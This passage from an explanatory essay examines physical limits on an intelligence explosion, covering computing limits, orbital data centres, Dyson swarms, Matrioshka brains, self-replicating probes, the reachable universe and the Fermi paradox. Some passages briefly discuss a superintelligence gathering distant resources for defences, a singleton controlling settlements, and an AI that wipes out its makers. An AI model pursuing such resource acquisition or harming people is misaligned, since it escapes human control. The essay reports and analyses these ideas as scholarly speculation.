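bits, where c is the speed of light. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that if an object held more, dropping it into a black hole could reduce the total entropy, or disorder, of the universe, which a generalised law of thermodynamics forbids. *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (2008) notes that the argument assumes an isolated object with weak gravity. For Lloyd's computer the bound is about 10^42 bits. Lloyd's own estimate of what radiation in that volume could store is much lower, about 2 × 10^31 bits.

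The table compares these limits with a chip and a brain. It assumes that the chip spends 1,000 watts on arithmetic alone and has 250 gigabytes of memory, and that the brain stores ten bits at each of about 10^14 connections between neurons.

| | AI chip | Human brain | Lloyd's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations a second | 7 × 10^15 | 10^15 to 10^16 | 5 × 10^50 |
| Memory in bits | 2 × 10^12 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^31 |

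The speed comparison is rough, because Lloyd counts logical steps and one arithmetic operation takes many of them. Even if each operation took 1,000 steps, his computer would be about 10^32 times as fast as the chip.

Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Running it would require complete control of its memory, a plasma at almost 600 million degrees. It would also have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations to avoid overheating. Even then, correcting the errors would use 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's total output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the speed limit about a thousandfold for a computer that does many operations at once, and a billionfold for one that works step by step.

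Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. If every atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit and changed it 10^15 times a second, the computer would do about 10^40 operations a second, still 10^24 times as many as the chip. Its memory would hold about 10^25 bits. Reading them one at a time would take about 300,000 years even at a trillion bits a second, so the computer would have to work on many parts of its memory at once. Forethought estimates that better chip technology could bring only a millionfold improvement. That is far less than Lloyd's estimate would allow, but it is a better guide to what an explosion might achieve with technology people can already foresee.

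### Whether more computation keeps helping

More computation has made AI more capable so far, and physics leaves room for vastly more of it, but the extra computation might not make AI much more capable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score, slightly less than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If that pattern continued, a millionfold increase would add 90 points, or between five and six times that gap. Nobody knows whether the pattern would continue that far, or what a model with such a high score could do outside the tests.

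But every further 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the last, which fits Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The computation needed to look further ahead in chess also grows quickly. If each position allowed 30 moves, a program that checked every possibility would need 30 times as much computation to look one move further ahead, and a million times as much would let it look only about four moves further. Stronger programs avoid most of this work by ignoring bad moves, so better algorithms can partly replace computation.

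Hutter points out that many AI algorithms do better the longer they run, but that in realistic learning problems they often level off below the best possible performance. Ord warns that today's training methods could level off in this way wherever a computer can't check the answers.

How much more computation helps depends on what a task lacks. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem already has the axioms and needs only to find the right steps, so more computation can keep helping until the theorem is proved. A historian who wants to know what two people said in an unrecorded conversation lacks evidence. More computation can extract a little more from surviving letters, but it can't recover a conversation that left no trace. AI research includes both kinds of work, since an AI can think up new training methods but needs experiments to learn which ones work.

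## Expansion within the solar system

Once computers approach the limits of physics, more computation takes more energy and matter. Earth has little of either compared with the rest of the solar system. Forethought's estimate that chip production could grow 10^5-fold is based on using only energy from Earth, which receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

### What Earth can supply

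Human civilisation uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off 3.86 × 10^26 watts. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(3.86 × 10^26 / 2 × 10^13) ≈ 44

| Amount of power | Watts | Doublings from today | Years at 2% annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 0 | 0 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 13 | 460 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.9 × 10^26 | 44 | 1,500 |

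The Kardashev scale, named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, classifies civilisations by how much power they use. In its usual modern form, a Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of a galaxy.

If energy use doubled every year, roughly the pace of Binder's industrial explosion, after 13 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that even a civilisation growing by 1% a year would outgrow Earth's energy and accessible materials within about 3,000 years, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*. Jupiter alone contains 2 × 10^27 kilograms of material, about 20 billion times what the magazine counts as available to people now.

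Heat would become a problem long before the sunlight ran out. Almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so it must get warmer to lose more. If the extra energy came from nuclear reactors, or from satellites that beamed it down, six doublings of energy use would eventually warm the planet by about 2 °C, and ten would warm it by well over 10 °C. Solar panels on the ground would cause much less warming, because most of the sunlight they use would have heated the ground anyway, but they take up land. Computers in space can use sunlight that would have missed Earth and radiate their heat directly into space.

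### Computing in orbit

Companies have so far put only a handful of AI chips in orbit. In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over his AI company, xAI. In a memo about the merger, Musk imagined launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, which would add 100 gigawatts of computing a year if each tonne supplied 100 kilowatts. Telecompetitor reports that he also saw a path to a terawatt a year and called a million-satellite constellation "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". According to The Space Review, he expected space to be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years.

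SpaceX was more cautious in its prospectus. Fortune (2026) reports that the company planned to start deploying AI satellites as early as 2028 but warned that the technology was unproven and might never be commercially viable.

On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million of these satellites, under the name Starmind. Each would be 70 to 75 metres long, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must put the first one in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040.

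The licence allows far more than rockets can currently launch. Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI* quotes Musk as saying that the world launched only about 3,000 tonnes into orbit in 2025. His plan to launch 100 gigawatts a year needs over 300 times as much. Even if SpaceX's new Starship rocket could carry 200 tonnes, that would take 5,000 launches a year. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, enough for about 3 gigawatts. He expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but his launch figures don't depend on his view of it.

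The computers flown so far are small. The Next Web reports that the start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, in November 2025. The next month, Starcloud ran a language model on the chip and became the first to train one in orbit. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a prototype satellite with four of its own AI chips, called TPUs, as part of Project Suncatcher, its research programme on computing in space. By the end of the month, the satellite had returned the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit, according to *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026). *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that on 1 December Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX.

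### Cooling, radiation, cost and repair

A computer in space has no air or water to carry its heat away, so it has to radiate all of it. A perfect radiator at 60 °C that faces empty space on both sides sheds about 1,400 watts per square metre. A 100-kilowatt satellite would therefore need at least 70 square metres of radiator, compared with about 330 square metres of solar panels at 22% efficiency. This is physically possible, but moving heat from small, hot chips to a large radiator takes pipes and other equipment, which add weight. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes combining the solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel. Nobody has shown that such a design works at scale.

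Radiation looks like less of an obstacle, at least for running models. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Google fired protons at a TPU to imitate conditions in orbit. A shielded chip would absorb a radiation dose of about 750 rad over a five-year mission. The memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, but the accumulated dose caused no permanent failures even at 15,000 rad.

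Particles can also change a result without triggering any warning. At the rate Google measured, this would happen to each chip about nine times a year. A chip that answered one query a second would give roughly one corrupted answer in three million. Training is harder to protect, since 10,000 chips working together would have a silent error about every six minutes, any of which could affect the model. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study.

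Their cost argument depends on cheap launches. They estimate that prices could fall from about $3,600 a kilogram to $200 by the mid-2030s if they keep dropping by 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. This would require about 180 Starship launches a year. At $200 a kilogram, launching a solar-powered satellite like SpaceX's Starlink would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of use, while American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt for a year's electricity. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites. Canales reports that, in four independent models of the full cost, computing in orbit costs between one and a half and more than three times as much as on the ground.

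Technicians on Earth can replace a failed chip, but there is no good way yet to do this in orbit. The simplest solution is to launch spares, which makes each working chip more expensive. If 5% of chips failed every year, a satellite would lose almost a quarter of them in five years.

Training a large model also requires very fast connections between chips. Google proposes flying 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one, often only 100 to 200 metres apart, and linking them by laser. A laser beam spreads out less over a short distance, so more of its light reaches the receiver and the link can carry more data. Google sent 800 gigabits a second each way in a laboratory, but each link would need about 10,000 gigabits a second.

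These are reasons to doubt that computing will soon be cheaper in orbit than on the ground, but they don't rule out large-scale computing in space. Even so, computing in low Earth orbit would use only a tiny fraction of the Sun's power. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the sunniest band of orbits has room for terawatts of computing, while the Sun gives off hundreds of trillions of terawatts.

Launching satellites at a constant rate would never capture much of the Sun's output. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* describes a later stage of SpaceX's plan, in which factories on the Moon would build satellites and electric launchers would send them into deep space, adding 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year. Even at the higher rate, reaching the Sun's output would take almost 400 billion years. To reach it in a reasonable time, the satellites would have to help build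 more satellites.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) set out to show how easily a civilisation could power launches to other galaxies. The first stage of their plan is a Dyson swarm, a large fleet of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. They propose to build it from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half the planet, made into mirrors, could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

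The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels would power machines that dig up rock and launch it into space, where factories would turn it into collectors. The new collectors would beam power back to Mercury, so the machines could launch more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power;
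- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet;
- half the material is suitable for collectors;
- turning it into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

The energy needed to lift the material hardly affects this timetable. Escaping Mercury's gravity takes about 9 million joules per kilogram, or 90 million at 10% efficiency. Half of each kilogram becomes about 0.13 square metres of mirror, which delivers 380 watts and so supplies that much energy in less than three days. But processing the material into a working mirror takes five years. Halving the collectors' efficiency would therefore add only about four years, while doubling the processing time would add more than 20. Cutting the processing time to six months would bring the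 total down to about five years.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do any task that people can, including building more machines and factories. This assumption of full automation is the most important one, because without it there is no feedback loop. They point out that a major government could already set up a small mining operation on Mercury, at great cost. Their plan requires such an operation to grow without needing proportionally more workers or parts from Earth.

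The machines on Mercury would have to make practically everything themselves, including replacements for their own worn parts. If they could make everything except one billionth of the collectors' mass, perhaps some of the chips, the missing parts would weigh 165 billion tonnes, and sending them from Earth at the 2025 launch rate would take 55 million years.

Armstrong and Sandberg support the assumption with examples from nature and a 1980 NASA design for a factory on the Moon that could copy itself. An acorn weighing a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, which shows that small self-copying systems can exist. But an acorn grows in soil and air that life has shaped for billions of years, and it doesn't have to make computer chips from bare rock. If an intelligence explosion produced AI that could design and run such factories, that AI would remove much of this difficulty, though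 the machines would still need testing on Mercury.

### The heat problem on Mercury

Heat is also a problem for Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable. Towards the end, the collectors would beam a large share of the Sun's power to Mercury. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman calculates that the planet's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvins to radiate this power away if all of it turned into heat. Mercury's rock and iron melt at about 2,000 kelvins, and the most heat-resistant materials melt at about 4,000. The growth would hit this limit roughly two decades into the project.

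At 2,000 kelvins, Mercury could radiate only about 7 × 10^19 watts. Even if as much power went into lifting material as into heat, dismantling the whole planet would take about 850 years. At 1,000 kelvins, which the machinery could withstand more easily, it would take almost 14,000 years.

Thinner mirrors would greatly reduce the material needed. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over a stiffer frame. If the collectors were a hundred times lighter than ones averaging half a millimetre thick, the project would need only 1% of Mercury. Lifting that much would take about 14 years at 2,000 kelvins or 230 years at 1,000. The builders could also mine asteroids, which have weaker gravity and can lose heat from many separate surfaces. The heat problem therefore rules out taking apart the whole planet in 31 years, but it doesn't rule out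 building a Dyson swarm.

A finished swarm would need constant steering. Project Dyson (2026), a website about building one, cites a study by the astronomer Brian Lacki which found that collisions would destroy most unmaintained swarms within a few million years.

### Bradbury's nested shells

A Dyson swarm could send its power elsewhere or use it for computing on site. In the 1990s, futurists imagined a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a giant planet. Robert Bradbury rejected the idea in a message to a mailing list, *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999). He argued that a solid object of that size could not use all of a star's power without melting, and that it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant.

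Robert Bradbury proposed arranging computers in shells around a star, one inside another like Russian matryoshka dolls, and called the structure a Matrioshka brain. The innermost shell would run on the star's light and give off heat. Each shell further out would absorb heat from the one inside it, use part of it for more computing, and give off the rest at a lower temperature. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury explains that each shell would orbit as close to the star as its materials could withstand. Hot inner shells might use diamond or silicon carbide, and cooler ones ordinary silicon.

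Landauer's limit, the least energy that erasing a bit can cost, gives a ceiling for such a machine. At 300 kelvins (27 °C) it is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so the Sun's output could pay for

3.86 × 10^26 / 2.9 × 10^−21 ≈ 1.3 × 10^47

bit erasures a second. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives a figure for the same temperature that leads to the same result. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle do more.

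Nesting the shells doesn't raise this limit. With perfect engines, shells at 1,200, 600 and 300 kelvins could together erase only as many bits as a single shell at 300 kelvins that used the sunlight directly. Nesting helps in practice because each material can work at a temperature that suits it and the hotter computers can be placed closer together.

A colder outer shell would raise the limit on computation, since erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature. The Sun could power ten times as many erasures at 30 kelvins as at 300. But a surface at 30 kelvins radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre, so the shell would need 10,000 times the area and 100 times the radius.

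Distance also slows communication. A shell that gave off all the Sun's power at 300 kelvins would be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and a signal would take 28 minutes to cross it. At 30 kelvins, crossing would take two days. Bradbury accepted that these delays would bring diminishing returns as the machine grew. Computers on opposite sides could work on separate problems and exchange results, but they could not think together at anything like the speed of a single chip.

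## Expansion to other stars and galaxies

Once a civilisation used the Sun's whole output, further growth in energy would have to come from other stars. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* divides history into six epochs. The first five run from physics and chemistry through life, brains and technology to the merger of people with their machines. In the sixth, "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads outward until it has put all matter and energy to use. Kurzweil expects a civilisation to begin this expansion within a few centuries of inventing simple machines. Because nobody has found signs of an expanding civilisation, he thinks humans are probably alone and that the expansion depends on them. Moravec had described a similar future in *Mind Children* (1988), in which a civilisation spreads out from the Sun and turns lifeless matter into mind.

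### Why growth slows beyond the Sun

The Milky Way gives off about 100 billion times as much power as the Sun, according to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(10^11) ≈ 37

If energy use kept doubling every year, a civilisation that used the Sun's entire output would need the entire output of the galaxy 37 years later. But light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Even at 1% growth a year, the civilisation would need the galaxy's entire output in about 2,500 years, long before it could spread that far.

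A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a steady speed v has, after t years, filled a sphere of volume

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

The territory of a civilisation expanding as a sphere at constant speed grows at a rate of 3/t, where t is the time since expansion began. This is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. Each doubling takes about 26% of the time that has already passed, so a civilisation that has been expanding for a million years needs another 260,000 years to double its territory. The growth exponent p is 2/3, because only settlements at the edge have unclaimed stars next to them. Growth is even slower once the sphere's diameter exceeds the thickness of the galaxy's disc.

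An explosion in energy use would end at about the scale of one star. Better software and computers could still get more thinking out of each star, until they too reached their limits. Ord points out that if a mind with a galaxy's resources would be more intelligent than one with a single star's, reaching that level would take a very long time.

### Probes that copy themselves

Armstrong and Sandberg propose spreading with self-replicating probes, machines that use local materials to build copies of themselves and whatever else a settlement needs. They guess that their replicator would weigh 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Other replicators range from a bacterium, which weighs less than a trillionth of a gram, to a cautious 1980 design that weighed 500 tonnes. Memory would take up little of the weight. A gram of diamond that stored one bit in each atom, using two kinds of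 carbon, could hold about 20 times one estimate of all the world's data.

A Dyson swarm would power electromagnetic guns or lasers to launch the probes, so each probe would need fuel only for slowing down. That fuel still makes up nearly all its weight. To stop from a speed v, a rocket needs a starting mass of

m₀ = m₁ exp[(c/u) artanh(v/c)]

where m₁ is the mass that arrives, c is the speed of light and u is the effective speed of the exhaust. For a fission rocket, u is about 4% of light speed. Stopping from half the speed of light then takes a rocket about a million times as heavy as the replicator, or roughly 31 tonnes.

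| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The last column assumes that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that half of this power reaches the probes. With 500-tonne replicators, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short by cosmic standards.

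The probes would fly directly to their target galaxies instead of hopping from one to the next. Each replicator that arrived would build a new swarm and send probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations could reach nearly every star.

Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about rocket efficiency and dust. If the fission engine converted half as much of its fuel into energy, the probe's launch mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to almost 10,000. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that for the longest journeys, about 31 probes would have to be launched for one to survive. This number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to more than 700 trillion.

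Slower expansion would be less demanding. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed. Launching it would take about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. At one launch a year, a civilisation could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years over 10,000 years. At this speed, a probe could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. But it would have to work after thousands or millions of years in space, and nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

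### The reachable universe

The expansion of space sets an outer limit that no improvement in probes could remove. Galaxies that gravity doesn't bind to ours are moving away, and their retreat is speeding up. A signal that leaves today at the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are now within a distance of

R = ∫ c dt/a(t), taken from today to ∞

Here a(t) is the scale of the universe relative to today. In the far future, distances between unbound galaxies will double about every 12 billion years. Light will then pass half as many galaxies in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, so the total number it ever passes is finite.

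Ord calculates that the reachable universe has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years. It contains around 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach, according to *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

This region shrinks quickly at lower speeds, because its volume depends on the cube of the distance travelled. At a steady 10% of light speed, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as at light speed. To keep up a steady speed, probes would have to stop and relaunch along the way. A probe that coasts loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, so Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probes get only about half as far as they would at a constant 50% of light speed.

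Delaying expansion would at first make little difference to how much could be reached. The reachable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or roughly one part in five billion of its volume.

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
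| 150 billion years | almost none (about 55 galaxies) |

Ord concludes that a delay of a million years would be worthwhile if it made success even slightly more likely. The expansion of space is therefore no reason to hurry an intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil's last epoch can't happen as he describes it, because no civilisation that starts from Earth could reach the whole universe. About 98% of the matter such a civilisation could reach is either dark matter, which people have little idea how to use, or extremely thin gas between galaxies. The limit on its reach applies if dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, stays constant. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach.

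### One mind across many galaxies

Light crosses a one-metre computer in about three billionths of a second. A single mind that filled the galaxy would have to make most of its decisions locally, because signals between its parts would take up to 100,000 years. The same delay limits Bostrom's singleton, which could control distant settlements only through rules it had given the settlers before they left.

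Between galaxies, even the number of messages is limited. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance R as a budget. If a probe travels to a colony at a distance D at a fraction v of light speed, and the colony and its home then exchange n messages one after another, the budget runs out when

D/v + nD = R

For NGC 300, which Olson gives as the nearest large galaxy outside our own group, the number of messages n is about 2,770, counting both directions. For a supercluster 230 million light-years away, it is about 70. Colonies beyond a certain distance could never send a message home. They would make up half the civilisation's final volume if it expanded at 26% of light speed, and seven-eighths at close to light speed.

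Settlements that can't consult one another might develop different goals. Ord thinks they could change so much that it would be reasonable to say new civilisations had replaced the original. Hanson has argued that a long series of short hops would favour colonies that expand fast and leave nothing behind, since these would found most of the later colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that direct flights leave little opportunity for this selection. If each new colony kept 95% of its parent's goals, a colony two steps from the original would keep about 90% of the original goals, and one a hundred steps away would keep less than 1%.

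This is a good answer to drift caused by repeated copying, but a colony could also change its own goals over the billions of years after it arrived. To prevent this, a civilisation would have to work out how to build trustworthy successors before it launched its probes. A participant in an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, similarly suggests that people might want to agree on some principles for all their descendants before spreading too far apart to coordinate.

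Drift could also be dangerous. Ivliev recounts Carl Sagan and William Newman's warning that probes copying themselves without restraint could infect the galaxy, so advanced civilisations might avoid building them.

### Reasons to expand

Physics seems to permit a civilisation to settle billions of galaxies, but this doesn't show that any would want to. The usual argument that they would is that more resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom applies it even to a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. Such an AI could use distant matter to build defences around the planet, or computers that work out how to run it better.

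Olson points out that this motive has an exact limit. A colony too far away to send anything home would be worthless to such an AI, so it would stop expanding at that distance. Answers from colonies within the limit could also take billions of years to arrive, too late for any goal with an earlier deadline. Expansion would go further if each colony had its own reason to settle the next galaxy, and it could then continue even if the colonies' goals drifted.

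Armstrong and Sandberg rely on a variety of possible motives for expansion instead of any single goal. A few enthusiasts, or a persecuted group trying to escape, could launch probes once energy was cheap enough. A government that wanted to stop them might send police probes everywhere first, which would also be a form of expansion. Governments might also expand to survive a disaster at home, or to prevent aliens from taking the same galaxies. With so many possible motives, universal restraint seems implausible in a divided civilisation. A singleton that controlled every launcher could enforce restraint at home, though it might still fear alien rivals.

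Ivliev describes an opposing view from the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argues that civilisations may hand large decisions to AI, and that a rational AI might see no point in spreading through the galaxy if people want to do so mainly for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that a rational AI would still want distant backups of life and knowledge. However, a backup needs only a few nearby stars, so this argument justifies only limited expansion, not filling the galaxy.

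### Hanson's grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues try to estimate from data how common expanding civilisations are in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call a civilisation "grabby" if it keeps expanding, visibly changes the regions it controls and prevents new civilisations from starting there independently. They think selection could produce this behaviour even if most civilisations don't want to expand, because the few that expand end up controlling most of the space.

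Their model needs three inputs:

- **The number of hard steps.** If advanced life requires n unlikely steps in sequence, its chance of appearing within a time T rises as T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. From the timing of events in Earth's history, Hanson and colleagues take six as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
- **How often grabby civilisations begin.** They assume that the present date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations start.
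- **How fast they expand.** They infer a speed above half that of light from the absence of any visibly altered regions in the sky.

The faster aliens expand, the less time people have to see them before they arrive. Suppose aliens start expanding a billion light-years away. If they travel at 10% of light speed, people on Earth could watch them coming for nine billion years. At 80%, the aliens would arrive only 250 million years after the first light from their expansion, so people would have little time to see them before losing the planet. People who see an empty sky are therefore more likely to live in a universe where expansion is fast.

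The model also explains why humans seem to have appeared early. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so if hard steps favour long-lived planets, most advanced life should appear much later than now. But grabby civilisations would fill the universe before then, so other advanced life would have to appear earlier.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is only about 0.15% of Ord's reachable universe, so alien neighbours would limit expansion far more than the stretching of space would. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) similarly finds that almost any plausible sighting of such a civilisation would mean some limit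 on the observer's own expansion.

These estimates depend heavily on one example, humanity, which hasn't yet expanded and may never. Geologists and astronomers also dispute the hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been none, and that humans appeared when they did because Earth's surface became habitable for each stage of life in turn. If so, humans may not be surprisingly early, and the model behind these estimates loses its main support. But advanced life would then probably be more common, which would make it harder to explain why we see no sign of it.

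### The empty sky

In 1950, Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. Armstrong and Sandberg make the question harder to answer by including aliens from other galaxies. If civilisations had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, they could have reached the Milky Way from more than 2.5 million galaxies. If they had left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, they could have come from 388 million galaxies.

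Any explanation for the absence of visible expanding civilisations, such as that expansion is impossible or that civilisations destroy themselves, must apply almost without exception, because a single surviving civilisation could spread widely enough to be seen. Destruction by AI is also a poor explanation, because an AI that wiped out its makers could itself expand. There would be no visible expansion only if the AI also died out or stayed where it was.

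Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give a simpler answer in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Nobody knows how likely life is to begin, and the plausible values cover an enormous range. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the galaxy has no other civilisations and a 10% chance that it has 1,000. The average is 100 other civilisations, which makes silence seem very surprising, but the chance of silence is still 90%. They find that humans could easily be alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe, and that the silence is no reason for pessimism about human survival.

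An empty sky fits Kurzweil's guess that humans are alone, but it doesn't support his claim that they will fill the universe. It is evidence against a universe where civilisations are common and usually expand visibly, but it can't show which of those assumptions is wrong. Expansion might also leave whole regions empty. In Geoffrey Landis's model, which Ivliev summarises, this can happen because probes have a limited range and some colonies never send out more. Expansion might also be hard to see. Armstrong and Sandberg note that people would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy.

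### Turning inward or waiting

The futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis, as Ivliev describes it, is that advanced civilisations turn inward to small, dense and efficient computers instead of spreading through space. Signal delay gives this idea some support, because a compact mind can combine its thoughts far faster than one that spans a galaxy. But separate minds can live around separate stars without needing to exchange thoughts quickly, and even very efficient computers need energy. Armstrong and Sandberg also object that every group in every civilisation would have to choose to turn inward, though most would never have been in contact.

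Other civilisations might also be silent because they are dormant, waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed this aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer sleep of some animals, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvins, but in more than a trillion years it will approach about 10^−30 kelvins. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits with it.

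Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a computer doesn't have to release its waste heat into space. It can use the temperature difference between two objects to erase bits and leave the resulting disorder in the colder one. The two objects allow a fixed number of erasures before they reach the same temperature, and waiting for the rest of the universe to cool doesn't increase that number. A civilisation would gain from waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such temperature difference.

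If the reply is right, a civilisation has no reason to sleep now and has a reason to expand. A civilisation that valued future computation would want to stop matter elsewhere from wasting usable energy, as stars do when they shine into empty space. Astronomers see galaxies full of stars shining this way. However, stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, as Ord notes, so a civilisation that could extract energy from the rest might not mind leaving them alight for a while.
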